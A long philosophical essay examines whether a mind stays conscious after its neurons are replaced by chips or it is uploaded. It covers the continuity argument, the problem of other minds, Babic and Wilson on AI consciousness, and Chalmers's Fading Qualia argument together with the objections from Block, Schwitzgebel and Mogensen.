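# How we could know that a being is still conscious after its substrate changes

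## What is known about the original human, and what changes with the substrate

Mind uploading is the hypothetical transfer of a human mind from a living brain to artificial hardware. Nobody can do this today, but philosophers have used the idea for decades to ask what consciousness depends on. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes how it might happen gradually. A tiny device enters a person's brain, attaches itself to a single neuron and learns to simulate that neuron's behaviour. Once the simulation is good enough, the device replaces the neuron, and the procedure moves on to the next one. Suppose a woman goes through this over several months, until chips have replaced all her neurons. She still recognises her family and says that nothing has changed.

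Before the operation she was conscious in the sense philosophers call phenomenal, meaning that there was something it was like to be her, to taste coffee or to have a headache. This differs from being awake, clever or talkative, all of which an onlooker can check. The substrate of a mind is the material and physical processes that realise it, and hers has changed from neurons to silicon. Here, "the original" means the biological woman before any change, and "the changed system" means whatever exists after part or all of her brain is replaced.

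Each chip takes in and sends out the same signals as the neuron it replaced, so the finished network is a functional isomorph of her old brain. This means that its parts stand in the same fine-grained causal relations and that it behaves identically. If a computer then replaces the chips and runs a detailed emulation of her brain, the result is an upload. These cases assume that such isomorphs are possible, which could be false. Chalmers points out that if some neurons work in a way that no computation can reproduce, no program will be an isomorph of a brain.

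The level of detail at which the functions match also matters. Pautz and Stoljar's *Themes in Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness* quotes Block's definition of the android Commander Data as a "merely superficial functional isomorph of us". Data matches humans only in the causal relations that everyday psychology recognises, such as pain leading to wincing. The woman's chips match her neurons one for one, so the case for her still being conscious is far stronger.

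### The continuity argument

Most people who hear the story will be inclined to reason like this:

1. The original was conscious.
2. The change of substrate left consciousness in place.
3. Therefore, the changed system is conscious.

This is the continuity argument, and its second line is the preservation premise. The argument is valid and hardly anyone will dispute its first line, so whether it succeeds depends on the preservation premise.

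Certainty that the original human is conscious does not show that consciousness survives a change of substrate, because only some properties survive such a change. Chalmers points out that a simulated rainstorm is not wet, whereas a simulated computer is a computer. Someone who knew only that the original storm was wet and the original computer computed could not work out which property a simulation would preserve. They would have to know what each property depends on or test the simulation directly. Neither option is available for consciousness, because there is no agreed theory of what it depends on and no "consciousness meter", in Chalmers's phrase, for testing the changed system.

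Suppose someone is certain that the original was conscious and 60 per cent confident that the operation preserved consciousness. The argument then supports only 60 per cent confidence that the changed system is conscious, and more evidence about the original would not raise that figure. The changed system might be conscious even if preservation failed, for example if the old consciousness ended halfway and the chips later gave rise to a new one, but that would need separate evidence, which the woman's past does not provide. No one can test the preservation premise by comparing consciousness before and after, because whether the system is conscious afterwards is the question in dispute.

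### Consciousness, identity and entitlement

Someone considering the operation will probably ask "will I survive?" Chalmers splits this into two questions, whether the upload will be conscious and whether it will be the same person. People often confuse the two. Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, remark that personal identity is "sometimes called consciousness", and the debate they enter is about identity. Scan-and-copy means freezing, slicing and scanning the brain, then building a replica from the data. Wiley and Koene's opponents hold that this kills the person and creates someone else, while gradual replacement keeps the person alive. Both sides can agree that the replica is conscious. The objection that the replica is "just a copy" is about identity and leaves open whether the replica is conscious.

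Chalmers separates the question of whether a system is conscious from whether it is the same person. He imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same kinds of conscious states. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead. So a system whose substrate has changed could be fully conscious and yet be a new person.

For comparison, Wiley and Koene suppose that gradual replacement and scan-and-copy produce physically identical objects, down to the last atom. If consciousness depends on how a system is now, and not on how it came about, then either both objects are conscious or neither is. On that view, gradual replacement cannot by itself make the end product conscious, though the intermediate stages might still help someone argue about whether it is. The feeling that "she was there the whole time" is mostly about identity.

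How anyone could justify an answer is a further question. Biological theorists of consciousness hold that no nonbiological system can be conscious, while functionalists hold that the right causal organisation is enough. One camp could be right about the woman without anyone being able to know it, and Tom McClelland defends agnosticism about artificial consciousness on roughly these grounds. Ned Block drew the same distinction in *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*. The Hard Problem is how to explain a conscious state in terms of its neurological basis. Block describes the Harder Problem as more epistemological and ties it closely to the problem of other minds.

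What a person is entitled to believe about the woman's consciousness also depends on who they are. Outside observers, such as the surgeon or her husband, have her behaviour, her words and the technical record of the operation. They never had direct access to her experience, so even their belief that the original was conscious rests on inference.

The woman deciding beforehand knows first-hand that she is conscious now, so she is better placed than the surgeon on that point. She has only the same kind of evidence as the surgeon about the system that will exist afterwards, and less of it, because she must choose before it has said anything. If she wrongly expects it to be conscious, she may not survive. Chalmers thinks that if an upload of him had no capacity for consciousness, then arguably he would no longer exist.

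If the changed system is conscious, it may have evidence of this that nobody else can have. Babic and Wilson (2026) hold in *The Problem of Other AI Minds* that if a subject judges by introspection that it is conscious, that judgement outweighs any negative finding others reach from outside. But an isomorph of the original person would say the same sentences whether or not it had any experience, so its saying "I am conscious" does not give other people that evidence.

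### How anyone knows that another human is conscious

The husband faces an instance of the problem of other minds, which is how to justify the belief that other people have inner lives. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* (2005), Alec Hyslop traces the problem to an asymmetry: each person sometimes knows directly that they are in a certain mental state, but never knows directly that someone else is. Telepathy would not help, because a person "plugged in" to another's pain would know that they were feeling a pain but still not know directly that anybody else was.

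In 1865, John Stuart Mill gave the traditional answer to how we know that other people have feelings. He argued by analogy from his own case, on two grounds. First, other people have bodies like his, and he knew such a body to be, for him, "the antecedent condition of feelings". Second, their behaviour shows the outward signs that he knew from experience to be "caused by feelings".

Critics soon raised several objections to Mill's argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's newer entry, *Other Minds*, sets out. One is that nobody could ever check the conclusion. Hyslop and Frank Jackson replied in 1972 that nobody could ever refute it either, so the two impossibilities cancel out. An objection that is harder to answer is that Mill generalises from a single case. A. J. Ayer answered that a person observes thousands of links between their own feelings and behaviour, in many different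 circumstances. This does not fully answer the objection, because all those links come from one body and are compatible with other bodies behaving the same way without having any mental states.

Hyslop and Jackson defended the single case more directly, arguing that one instance is enough if it establishes a causal link, and that a person's own case can do that. *A defense of Mill on other minds* (2003) makes a similar point on Mill's behalf: the inference is justified only if behaviour and feelings are connected and not merely correlated. Mill is usually read as relying on the link between feelings and behaviour. Hyslop later came to think that this was a mistake, because it relies on the principle that like effects have like causes, and that principle is false. Another person's wince, for example, might have a purely physical cause. The reverse principle, that like causes have like effects,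 is sound, so the inference should start from the body. My brain states cause my mental states, and another person has brain states like mine, so they have mental states like mine too.

Inference to the best explanation is now the more popular answer. Its proponents treat other minds much as physicists treat electrons, as unobserved things whose existence best explains what we observe. Robert Pargetter defended this view in 1984 and found its rivals implausible, including the hypotheses that God works other people like puppets and that only Pargetter's own behaviour has mental causes. Babic and Wilson agree that, for humans, the ordinary hypothesis that others have minds is the best explanation. Its rivals make one person a bizarre exception and fit badly with the science linking brain processes to reported experience. Andrew Melnyk objected in 1994 that behaviour alone would never lead anyone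 to posit something that *hurts*. The reasoner has to draw on their own experience to do that, so this approach also relies on a single case.

Followers of Wittgenstein reject the attempt to infer a hidden mind from behaviour. They hold that behaviour is a criterion of mind, not a symptom of it, and that the link between itching and scratching is part of the concept of an itch. If that were right, a woman with a silicon brain would presumably meet the criteria by behaving in ordinary ways, such as complaining about the coffee. Critics answer that a conceptual link does not allow anyone to infer an unseen inner state from behaviour. If it fails to do so for beings with neurons, it is hard to see how it could for beings with chips.

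### What the change of substrate takes away

The operation leaves one of Mill's two grounds intact, because the changed system behaves just as the original would have. It also has the same face, hands and heart. But chips have replaced its neurons, the one part of the body that anyone has reason to connect with consciousness and, on Hyslop's account, the part that made the inference sound. The surgeon can no longer argue from like causes to like effects without first deciding whether the chips are sufficiently like neurons. They are if neurons matter only for the signals they pass on, but not if something else about neurons matters. Deciding which is true amounts to deciding whether to accept the preservation premise.

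The behaviour that remains is weaker evidence of consciousness than it seems. If the chips copy every neuron exactly, the woman will say "nothing has changed" whether or not she is conscious. Her sentence has a probability of 1 on both hypotheses, so by Bayes's rule it leaves the odds unchanged. In a real operation, nobody could be sure that the copies were exact, so her fluency would be good evidence that the engineering had worked. That would support the view that she is conscious for anyone who already believed that good engineering preserves consciousness.

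A sceptic can rightly make the same argument about ordinary people, since neurons also determine what a person says. This is why the case for other minds never rested on behaviour alone. An observer can also reason that another human's brain is the same kind as his own, which he knows from the inside to go with experience, but he can't reason this way about a system whose substrate has changed.

A change of substrate weakens inference to the best explanation less. Denying that other humans are conscious makes one person the sole exception among humans. Denying that a silicon brain is conscious is easier to defend, because it draws a line between two kinds of material and leaves the person drawing it on the same side as every other human. But that person should still be able to say what it is about neurons that matters, and Chalmers says he knows of no principled difference that would let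 biological systems be conscious and rule out all others. He admits that nobody has any idea how silicon could be conscious, but adds that the same is true of neurons.

The origin of the woman's words also fits easily with the hypothesis that the changed system is conscious. She learned to use "pain" and "red" while she was conscious, and the organisation that now produces those words is a copy of the one that her experience accompanied. This history distinguishes the changed system from a machine built to sound human. It explains where the words came from, but it doesn't establish whether experience accompanies them now.

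If functionalism is true, being in pain is just being in a state with certain causes and effects, so the changed system is in pain whenever the original would have been. But according to Hyslop's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we can't rely on functionalism to show this, because it is a theory about minds in general, and nobody can know that it holds in general until they know which other minds there are. The direct evidence for it comes from the theorist's own experience. Every functionalist so far has had a biological brain, so that evidence has never included a case of the organisation without the neurons.

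### Babic and Wilson on artificial minds

In April 2026, Babic and Wilson distinguished three readings of the problem of other minds for artificial intelligence. On the sceptical reading, the question is whether anyone can rule out scenarios in which everything appears just as it does but no other conscious being exists. The justificatory reading assumes that people are warranted in taking certain others to be conscious, and the question is how they get that warrant. On the categorical reading, the question is whether any procedure could establish that the beings in question are conscious without assuming at the start that they are.

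They adopt the categorical reading for AI systems, and it is also the right one for the changed system. The justificatory reading fits the original human, because her husband was warranted in believing her conscious and the only puzzle was how. After the operation he sees the same face, so he will naturally go on treating her consciousness as a given whose justification is a matter for philosophers. Much of the continuity argument's appeal comes from applying the justificatory reading to the changed system in this way.

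Their main point about the argument by analogy is that similar behaviour supports an inference to consciousness only when it plausibly has the same cause as it has in oneself. If Mill had had good reason to believe that a hidden puppeteer produced the behaviour of the people around him, its similarity to his own would not have been evidence that they were conscious. Language models fail this condition, they argue, because engineers train them on enormous amounts of human text to produce human-sounding text, by a process that bears no resemblance to how humans learn to speak. They argue that inference to the best explanation fails too, because a model fitted to predict human dialogue can be expected to answer "yes" sometimes when someone asks whether it is conscious.

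Babic and Wilson conclude that people are not in a position to establish that an AI system is conscious, or that it isn't, since the failure of an analogy with humans doesn't prove that consciousness is absent. They limit this conclusion to today's statistical learning models and the successors expected in the near to medium term, and they decline to speculate about radically different systems.

A human brain whose neurons have been replaced with chips is a radically different system, but several objections to attributing consciousness to AI systems don't apply to it. One objection is that an AI system has no clearly bounded body and can run in many places at once. This applies to an upload, but not to a woman with chips in her skull. Another is that nobody can tell whether the internal architecture of a large model resembles that of a conscious creature, whereas an isomorph is built to have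 that resemblance. The puppeteer worry is also weaker, because nobody trained the chips to imitate her conversation. Each chip imitates a neuron, and the conversation emerges through the same sequence of steps as before.

Babic and Wilson allow that designed similarity might keep some of its force if the designers had duplicated "the physical and biological basis" of a being justifiably believed to be conscious. The woman's chips don't meet the biological part of this condition, because they duplicate only the organisation of her brain. A molecule-for-molecule copy would meet the whole condition, and the preservation premise has to cover the difference between that copy and the changed system.

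One of Babic and Wilson's arguments applies fully to her. The scientific evidence linking particular brain functions to consciousness comes ultimately from human introspection, and so from cases in which neurons carried out those functions. If neurons and functional organisation together cause consciousness, it does not follow that functional organisation causes it alone, or together with something other than neurons. The existing evidence therefore does not support the preservation premise. Babic and Wilson accept that functionalism might still be true, but they claim that nobody has evidence for it from cases without neurons.

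This is a serious difficulty, but without some restriction the argument proves too much. Every creature known to be conscious has also had a metabolism and lived on Earth, and few people would treat either as a possible requirement for consciousness without some reason to think it relevant. Babic and Wilson extend the analogy from humans to birds, whose brains have no neocortex and differ from a mammal's in the structure of their tissue. They don't extend it beyond neurobiology because the parts associated with consciousness in the known cases are neurobiological. That is a fair reason to be cautious about whether silicon can support consciousness, but it isn't a reason to think that it can't.

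Observing more unaltered brains will not settle the question, because A and B occur together in all of them. The two have to be separated, either in the laboratory or in a thought experiment. The best-known thought experiment of this kind is Chalmers's argument from replacing neurons one at a time, which goes back to *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995).

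## Replacing neurons one at a time: the argument that consciousness persists

Most people first think of a cruder argument than Chalmers's. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. If a surgeon replaces one of them with a chip that does the same job, nobody expects the patient to lose consciousness, and nobody expects it after the second or third replacement either. No single replacement ends her consciousness, so she must still be conscious when the last neuron has been replaced.

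In a 2024 blog post, *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives the usual reason for trusting each step. As far as anyone knows, consciousness belongs to large assemblies of neurons, and a difference of one neuron rarely has a dramatic effect unless it cascades into bigger differences. This is good evidence about single neurons, but it is equally good evidence that the surgeon could remove one and put nothing in its place, since people lose neurons throughout their lives without noticing. If the small size of each step were enough to show that consciousness survives the whole series, it would also show that a woman with an empty skull is conscious. Whatever makes replacement safer than removal must involve the chip doing the neuron's job.

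In *What Is a Mind?*, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff sets out a version of the argument in which replacing one chunk of a brain with a gadget that plays the same causal role leaves experience the same. Replacing another chunk must then also leave it the same and, "by the same reasoning", so must replacing the whole brain. But the rest of the brain was still biological when the first gadget went in. The reasoning extends to the last chunk only if experience survived the first replacement because the gadget played the same causal role. Someone who thinks that neurons matter will say that it survived because plenty of neurons were left.

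### Why the simple argument is a sorites

This pattern of reasoning is a sorites, after the Greek word for a heap. A million grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain away from a heap always seems to leave a heap, so a single grain is a heap. Written out for the brain, with n as the number of chips, the argument runs:

1. The system with no chips is conscious.
2. For every n, if the system with n chips is conscious, so is the system with n + 1 chips.
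3. Therefore, the system with 86 billion chips is conscious.

Anyone who accepts the first two lines can reach the conclusion by applying line 2 repeatedly. We know that the matching line about heaps is false because we can see that a single grain isn't a heap, even though nobody can name the grain at which the line fails. With the brain, we know only that the woman was conscious before her operation, and we are trying to find out whether she is conscious afterwards.

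Some properties survive gradual replacement. Suppose a builder replaces the red bricks in a wall, one at a time, with yellow bricks of the same weight. No single replacement changes the wall's weight, and none seems to turn the wall from red to not red. At the end, the wall weighs the same but is yellow. So we can't tell from the small size of the steps whether consciousness would persist like the weight or be lost like the colour.

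The argument also works in reverse. Someone convinced that the all-silicon brain is unconscious could start there, say that putting back one neuron never makes an unconscious brain conscious, and conclude that the woman was never conscious. Since that conclusion is absurd, they have to reject line 2, but they have no reason to mind because they already doubted it.

### Why near-certainty at each step is not enough

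A more cautious person might say only that each replacement is almost certain to be harmless. Suppose each one has a 1 in 100 billion chance of ending consciousness, independently of all the others. The chance that consciousness comes through all 86 billion replacements is

(1 − 1/100,000,000,000)^86,000,000,000 ≈ e^(−0.86) ≈ 0.42

which leaves about a 58 per cent chance that it has gone by the end. At 1 in a trillion per step, the overall chance of loss falls to about 8 per cent. To be 99 per cent confident of the final result, one would need the risk at each step to be below about 1 in 8.6 trillion, and nobody has grounds for that kind of precision about consciousness.

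The calculation is a bad model of the philosophical doubt, which is about whether a single general law holds. It would suit a worry about faulty chips, because we may learn little about one chip from the failure of another. Someone might be 60 per cent confident that consciousness depends only on organisation, and think that otherwise a brain made entirely of silicon has no experience. If the law holds, every replacement is harmless, and if it doesn't, consciousness is lost at some point during the replacements. For this person, the overall chance of loss is 40 per cent, however many neurons the brain has.

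Divided evenly among the 86 billion steps, that 40 per cent gives each step about 1 chance in 215 billion of doing harm, so this person is nearly certain that any particular replacement is harmless. Even someone who is sure that the silicon brain is unconscious, but has no idea where in the series the loss occurs, gives each step only 1 chance in 86 billion of causing it. Believers and disbelievers are both almost sure that each replacement is harmless, so that confidence is no evidence for either view. Dividing the operation into smaller steps makes each step look safer without reducing the total doubt.

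### From Pylyshyn's chips to Searle's patient

The replacement story entered the debate largely as an objection to John Searle. In 1980 Searle argued that running the right program could never be enough for understanding, because a mind needs causal powers like those of a brain. Pylyshyn (1980), in *The ‘causal power’ of machines*, imagined integrated circuits replacing more and more of your brain cells, each with the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaced. He took Searle's view to imply that you would probably go on talking just as you do now, except that "you would eventually stop meaning anything by it", and what other people heard as words would be only noises to you.

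Pylyshyn was writing about meaning, so his story must be adapted to apply to consciousness. It also relies on readers finding the outcome astonishing, as he did, and Searle didn't have to share that reaction. Pylyshyn's question about biology has held up better. Searle had compared thinking to lactation, which requires the right sort of body. Pylyshyn answered that milk is a substance with a chemical nature, and asked whether Searle thought the brain secreted meaning too, so that one might test for it by titrating the tissue. He also asked whether the level that mattered was cells, protein molecules or atoms, since one could simulate any of them in something else. Anyone who thinks that silicon can't be conscious has to answer the same question.

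Steven Savitt took up a similar scenario in a 1982 reply to Searle, and Cuda (1985) retold it with tiny people in place of chips. Each of these homunculi knows a great deal of neurophysiology and carries a device that can read and change a neuron's state. A man named Fred agrees to a series of operations, beginning with the removal of a single neuron, and the homunculi gradually take over from his neurons. Cuda was arguing against physicalists who, like Searle, reject functionalism because it attributes consciousness to things such as brain simulators made of water pipes, and he left dualist objections aside. Homunculi work well for this argument because Fred ends up as the sort of contraption that these physicalists refuse to call conscious.

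In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec imagines a robot surgeon that simulates a thin layer of a patient's brain tissue. The patient is awake and can press a button to try out the simulation in place of the tissue. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon moves on to the next layer. If the simulation is exact, the patient will say they are satisfied whatever has happened to their experience.

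In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle described several ways the operation might turn out. The chips might preserve both experience and behaviour. The patient's mind might carry on but lose control of the body, until the patient was paralysed. Or, in the outcome Chalmers quotes, experience might shrink until none was left while behaviour continued. In that version, the doctors hold up something red and ask the patient what they see. The patient wants to cry out that they are going blind, but hears their own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me."

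Searle's outcomes all begin with the same operation, so the thought experiment alone cannot support the preservation premise. The argument also needs a reason to rule out the outcomes that contradict that premise.

### Organizational invariance

Chalmers argues that consciousness persists as part of his defence of a general law, the principle of organizational invariance. He first defines a system's functional organisation by the number of its components, the states each component can be in, and the rules by which each component's state and the system's output depend on the previous states of all the components and on the input. This definition leaves open what the components are, so if glial cells, the brain's other main type of cell, do more than keep neurons alive, they count as components and the surgeon has to replace them too.

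According to Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance, any functional isomorph of a conscious system has exactly the same kind of experiences as the original. Functional isomorphs must match in enough detail to determine their behavioral dispositions. They must also be in corresponding states at the time, because otherwise, as Chalmers notes, his sleeping twin would count as his isomorph without sharing his experiences.

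For the woman with the chips, this principle would imply the preservation premise, which requires only that she still has some experience. It would also imply that coffee tastes the same to her as it did before.

Chalmers means the principle as a law of nature. He doesn't dispute that many philosophers can conceive of an isomorph with no inner life and see no contradiction in it, but he denies that such an isomorph could exist under the laws of the actual world. He points out that we can also conceive of a world without relativity, and this doesn't falsify Einstein's theory.

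### The Fading Qualia Argument

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red or the throb of a headache. A system has absent qualia if it is an isomorph of a conscious being but feels nothing. *Fading qualia and dancing qualia* (Speaks, 2018) reduces the argument to two premises: if absent qualia are possible, so are fading qualia, and fading qualia are impossible. Together, these imply that absent qualia are impossible.

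The full story has three characters. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, calls the human Dave, a part for which Chalmers originally cast himself. Dave is at a basketball game, surrounded by shouting fans and bright uniforms. Robot is his isomorph in silicon. Between them is a series of systems with more and more chips. The first chip needs tiny transducers to turn its neighbours' electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, and effectors to turn its own output back again. When two neighbouring neurons have both gone, an ordinary digital connection can link their chips, so the biochemistry retreats to the edge of a growing patch of silicon and finally disappears. The argument then goes as follows:

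1. Suppose that Robot has no experience.
2. A series of systems connects Dave to Robot. Each has one more chip than the one before, and all of them are isomorphs of Dave.
3. Somewhere along the series, then, consciousness either goes out all at once or fades through weaker stages.
4. It does not go out all at once.
5. If it fades, some system in the middle, whom we can call Joe, is conscious, rational and in good working order, and yet is wrong about almost everything he is experiencing.
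6. There could be no such being.
7. So Robot has experience after all.

Chalmers argues against the sudden loss in line 4 on the grounds that any particular point for it, such as when 50 or 25 per cent of the neurons are left, would be arbitrary. A surgeon who switched back and forth between the critical neuron and its chip would make a whole field of experience disappear and return. If that neuron were itself replaced a few molecules at a time, exchanging a few molecules would determine whether the experience existed, and no known fundamental law contains a jump like that.

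The obvious reply is that small causes sometimes have large effects, as when one extra lorry brings down a bridge. Chalmers answers that such sensitive systems still obey continuous laws, so there are intermediate cases with intermediate results, and the analogy implies that experience would fade. The bridge also collapses through a cascade, in which each failing part overloads the next. No cascade can happen between Dave and Robot, because each new chip sends its neighbours the same signals the old neuron would have sent. Experience would have to vanish without any other part of the brain behaving differently. The objection that the point of loss would be arbitrary is weaker, since nature contains plenty of constants that look arbitrary, but a sudden loss is still a lot to accept just to avoid saying that Robot is conscious.

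The remaining possibility is that experience fades gradually, as it does for Joe. Where Dave sees bright red and yellow, Joe perhaps sees tepid pink and murky brown. He hears the crowd as a distant rumble and feels a slight twinge instead of Dave's throbbing headache. The details could be different, but there has to be some such stage, because if experience kept all its brightness and fine distinctions until it disappeared, the loss would again be sudden.

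Joe is Dave's isomorph, so he raves about the uniforms and complains about the noise. His visual system still discriminates between shades that, by hypothesis, look the same to him. If a person's judgments depend on how their mind functions, Joe also sincerely judges that his experience is vivid.

Experience fades when people fall asleep, and Chalmers supposes that it also dwindles as one goes back along the evolutionary chain from humans to trilobites. In both cases, capacities dwindle too. Someone who is nodding off doesn't think she is wide awake and having intense experiences, unless she has started to dream. Joe's experience, however, would fade while all his capacities stayed at full strength.

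Searle's patient might be an objection to line 5, since that patient is not mistaken. They know that they are going blind but can't say so. Chalmers replies that nothing in the system could hold this knowledge. The remaining neurons are doing what they would have done in Dave, where they helped to support thoughts about the game, and Searle would hardly want to credit the chips with the new belief. The patient's thoughts would have changed from "Nice basketball game" to "I seem to be stuck in a bad horror movie!" without any part of the brain working differently. That can't be right unless beliefs can be entirely independent of the brain. The reply rules out a patient who notices the loss, but it does not show that experience persists. Experience might still fade without the subject noticing, as it does for Joe.

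### How this differs from the simple argument

Some critics object that the Fading Qualia Argument is just a sorites. Chalmers denies this. A sorites works by ignoring a continuum, such as the one between heaps and non-heaps. Chalmers allows that there may be a continuum between rich experience and none, and gives a separate reason to think that no isomorph of Dave lies in the middle of it.

Mogensen explains the denial by noting that the simple argument must assume that if one system in the series is conscious, so is the next. Chalmers does not assume this. He allows, at least for the sake of argument, that experience could fade gradually to nothing, which means that one more chip might eliminate the last trace of it.

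He is right about the logical form, so confidence in the conclusion depends mainly on two general claims rather than on billions of separate steps. The claims are that consciousness does not disappear suddenly and that there could be no one like Joe. Suppose someone sees a 10 per cent chance that sudden loss is possible and a 20 per cent chance that a Joe is possible, and accepts the rest of the argument. They should be at least 70 per cent confident that Robot is conscious, however many neurons Dave has. Mogensen goes on to argue that an opponent can also resist the argument because consciousness has vague boundaries, but that objection is different from calling the argument a sorites.

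The argument still needs the series because it starts from the reliability of conscious beings. If Robot feels nothing, there is nobody to be mistaken when Robot claims to see red. Joe still has some experience, so he can be wrong about it.

### What it would establish

If the argument is sound, any functional isomorph of a conscious human is conscious. This is the preservation premise for every changed system that matches the original closely enough. We could not infer anything about the changed system from the original's consciousness alone, but the argument depends on it because the series of replacements has to start with someone who has experience.

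The argument compares a series of possible systems, so no one has to undergo the operation, and Robot could have come straight from a factory. The argument therefore applies equally to gradual replacement over several months and to scan-and-copy, provided that both produce an isomorph.

Chalmers extends the reasoning beyond chips. Homunculi could replace the neurons, as could ordinary-sized people in radio contact with the body. These people could then take over each other's tasks until one person does all the work and keeps a written record of every component's state. On his argument, the whole system is conscious if it keeps the same causal organisation, even among marks on paper, though the person doing the work does not have its experiences. This matters for uploads because an ordinary computer also uses a few processors to work through many components. Some readers will find the one-person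 system so absurd that they reject one of the premises. Chalmers thinks intuition is as poor a guide to whether this system is conscious as it is to whether a collection of neurons is.

The argument does not establish what Robot's experience is like. Even if it succeeds, Robot might see blue where Dave sees red, since someone with inverted colours need not be wrong about how vivid or varied their colour experiences are. Chalmers addresses that possibility with a companion argument, the Dancing Qualia Argument.

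The conclusion also depends on silicon being able to do everything a neuron does. If it cannot, there are no silicon isomorphs, and the principle of organizational invariance could be true without applying to any of the cases that interest us. Mogensen stresses that the principle is consistent with every isomorph of a conscious brain being made of neurons, glia and the like. Chalmers distinguishes this from practical problems, such as fitting the chips in the skull, which he thinks have no bearing on the principle. The argument is good evidence that the woman in the story is conscious only to the extent that we have good evidence that her chips match her neurons at a fine enough grain. It is not evidence of consciousness in a system that merely talks and behaves like a human, as Commander Data does.

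### The generalisation that carries the weight

Most of the argument's force comes from line 6, which is an empirical claim. Chalmers considers it one of the most salient facts about experience that a conscious being with the right concepts can at least form reasonable judgements about its experience. He finds no contradiction in the idea of Joe, but rejects it because, in every familiar case, conscious beings can generally judge their own experience roughly correctly when they are neither distracted nor irrational.

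The claim allows for mistakes about one's own experience, even fairly interesting ones, as long as they are not massive and systematic. It also doesn't cover people whose rational processes are impaired. Chalmers gives the example of blind patients who believe they can see, but argues that Joe has no such impairment because his cognitive mechanisms work as well as Dave's. Ned Block disputes this, arguing that whatever Joe uses to introspect is plainly malfunctioning.

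The evidence that people judge their own experience accurately is less direct than the evidence for most generalisations about people. Checking someone's judgements would require comparing them with her experience, which nobody else can do. As with other minds in general, each of us has to generalise from our own case to creatures of the same kind, and Joe may not be of the same kind because his brain is half silicon.

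All the familiar cases involve neurons, as Babic and Wilson stressed, so an opponent can also generalise from them that consciousness requires neurons. The cases fit this rule and the rule about accurate judgement equally well, but the two rules cannot both hold all the way along the series. If consciousness requires neurons, then Robot is unconscious and, unless the loss is sudden, the rule about accurate judgement fails at Joe.

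Chalmers can fairly say that his rule is the better one to extend, because it ties consciousness to thinking, whereas the link with neurons might be an accident of how minds arose on Earth. Giving up his rule would also mean accepting that someone who seems perfectly sensible could be completely wrong about their own experience. But the opponent can reply that people may be right about their experience because their judgements respond to signals from the parts of the brain that produce it. If so, chips that sent the same signals without producing any experience would lead Joe to the same judgements, and he could not tell that they were false.

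## Whether consciousness could end without anyone noticing

Joe, the half-silicon man at the basketball game, is the weak point of the Fading Qualia Argument. The argument depends on the claim that he could not exist, because he would be conscious and rational but wrong about nearly everything he feels. Chalmers describes him as "suffering from no functional pathology". Anyone who thinks that Robot feels nothing has to dispute that description or explain how consciousness could disappear along the series without anyone in it being like Joe.

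### Is Joe's introspection working?

Ned Block disputed the description in 2023. A pale pink experience normally leads a person to judge that she is seeing pale pink, but Joe's leads him to insist that he is seeing bright red. Joe is malfunctioning in the same way as a fuel gauge that reads "full" when the tank is nearly empty, even if every wire in the gauge carries the same current as it would with a full tank.

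Chalmers counts Joe as healthy because Joe's parts interact exactly as Dave's do. Block objects that relying on this standard begs the question, because it ignores experience. Mogensen finds the objection understandable, since the two sides disagree about whether functional organisation settles everything that matters here. Chalmers could drop the word "pathology" and list the conditions that make people misjudge their experience, such as distraction and self-deception, but he would then need a reason to leave out Joe's condition.

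Block illustrates this with a theory he doesn't take very seriously. Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose have proposed that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, tiny tubes that help a cell keep its shape. Someone who believes the theory would expect Joe, who has lost half of his microtubules, to misjudge his own experience. The accuracy of ordinary people is no evidence against that, because everyone who has ever judged their own experience accurately had microtubules in their neurons. The theory may well be false, but Chalmers's thought experiment doesn't refute it.

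Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* that Joe's mistake would be unsurprising. He compares Joe to someone with excellent eyesight who looks at a red tree through a device that turns the red light green. She will say the tree is green, because the light reaching her eyes is the light a green tree would send. Joe's chips likewise send the rest of his brain the signals that normally go with seeing red.

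Schwitzgebel also questions whether the argument could persuade its intended audience, people who are unsure whether Robot is conscious. They can't yet trust Robot when it claims to see red, but they do trust Dave. They could extend their trust in Dave along the series towards Robot, or their mistrust of Robot back towards Dave, and the set-up gives them no reason to prefer either direction. This is the audience problem, in which a test fails to persuade the people whose doubts it was meant to settle.

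The best reply to Block is that Joe's malfunction would be unlike any that we know of. Patients with Anton syndrome are blind and deny it, but they have detectable brain damage. Joe has no detectable fault in how his brain processes information, because every signal in it is the one a healthy brain would send. Mogensen agrees that Joe's case is bizarre, and wouldn't be surprised if someone repaired this part of the argument. Resisting the argument as Block does therefore requires accepting that a clear-headed person's beliefs about their own experience might have almost nothing to do with that experience. Mogensen offers another way to resist it for people who can't accept this.

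### Vagueness and the bronze statue

Mogensen's first reply relies on vagueness. A word is vague if it has borderline cases, as "tall" does. On one view, if a man is borderline tall, the sentence "he is tall" is neither true nor false, which philosophers call a truth-value gap. Supervaluationism explains these gaps in terms of all the acceptable ways of making a word precise, such as drawing the line for "tall" at 178, 181 or 183 centimetres. A sentence is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Some versions add degrees of truth, so that a sentence is truer the more of the acceptable lines make it true.

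The word "brain" is vague too. Suppose, for illustration, that acceptable definitions set the minimum share of neurons among the working parts anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent. A head with 80 per cent neurons then definitely contains a brain, one with 20 per cent definitely doesn't, and at 50 per cent it is indeterminate.

Now suppose that an experience is a kind of brain activity, in the way that water is H2O. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but was made of something else wouldn't be water. On this view, activity in a set of chips wouldn't be an experience, however closely it matched the activity in a brain. Dave's experience of the game is a particular pattern of activity spread across his brain. The surgeon never changes that pattern, but as chips replace neurons, it becomes less and less clear that the pattern is still *brain* activity.

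The patient, then, definitely has Dave's vivid experience at the start of the series and definitely lacks it by the end. In the middle, where Joe is, it is indeterminate whether he has it. He definitely has no other experience at any point in the series, because no other pattern is present. So Joe never sees tepid pink or hears a distant rumble. He has either the full experience or none, and there is no fact about which.

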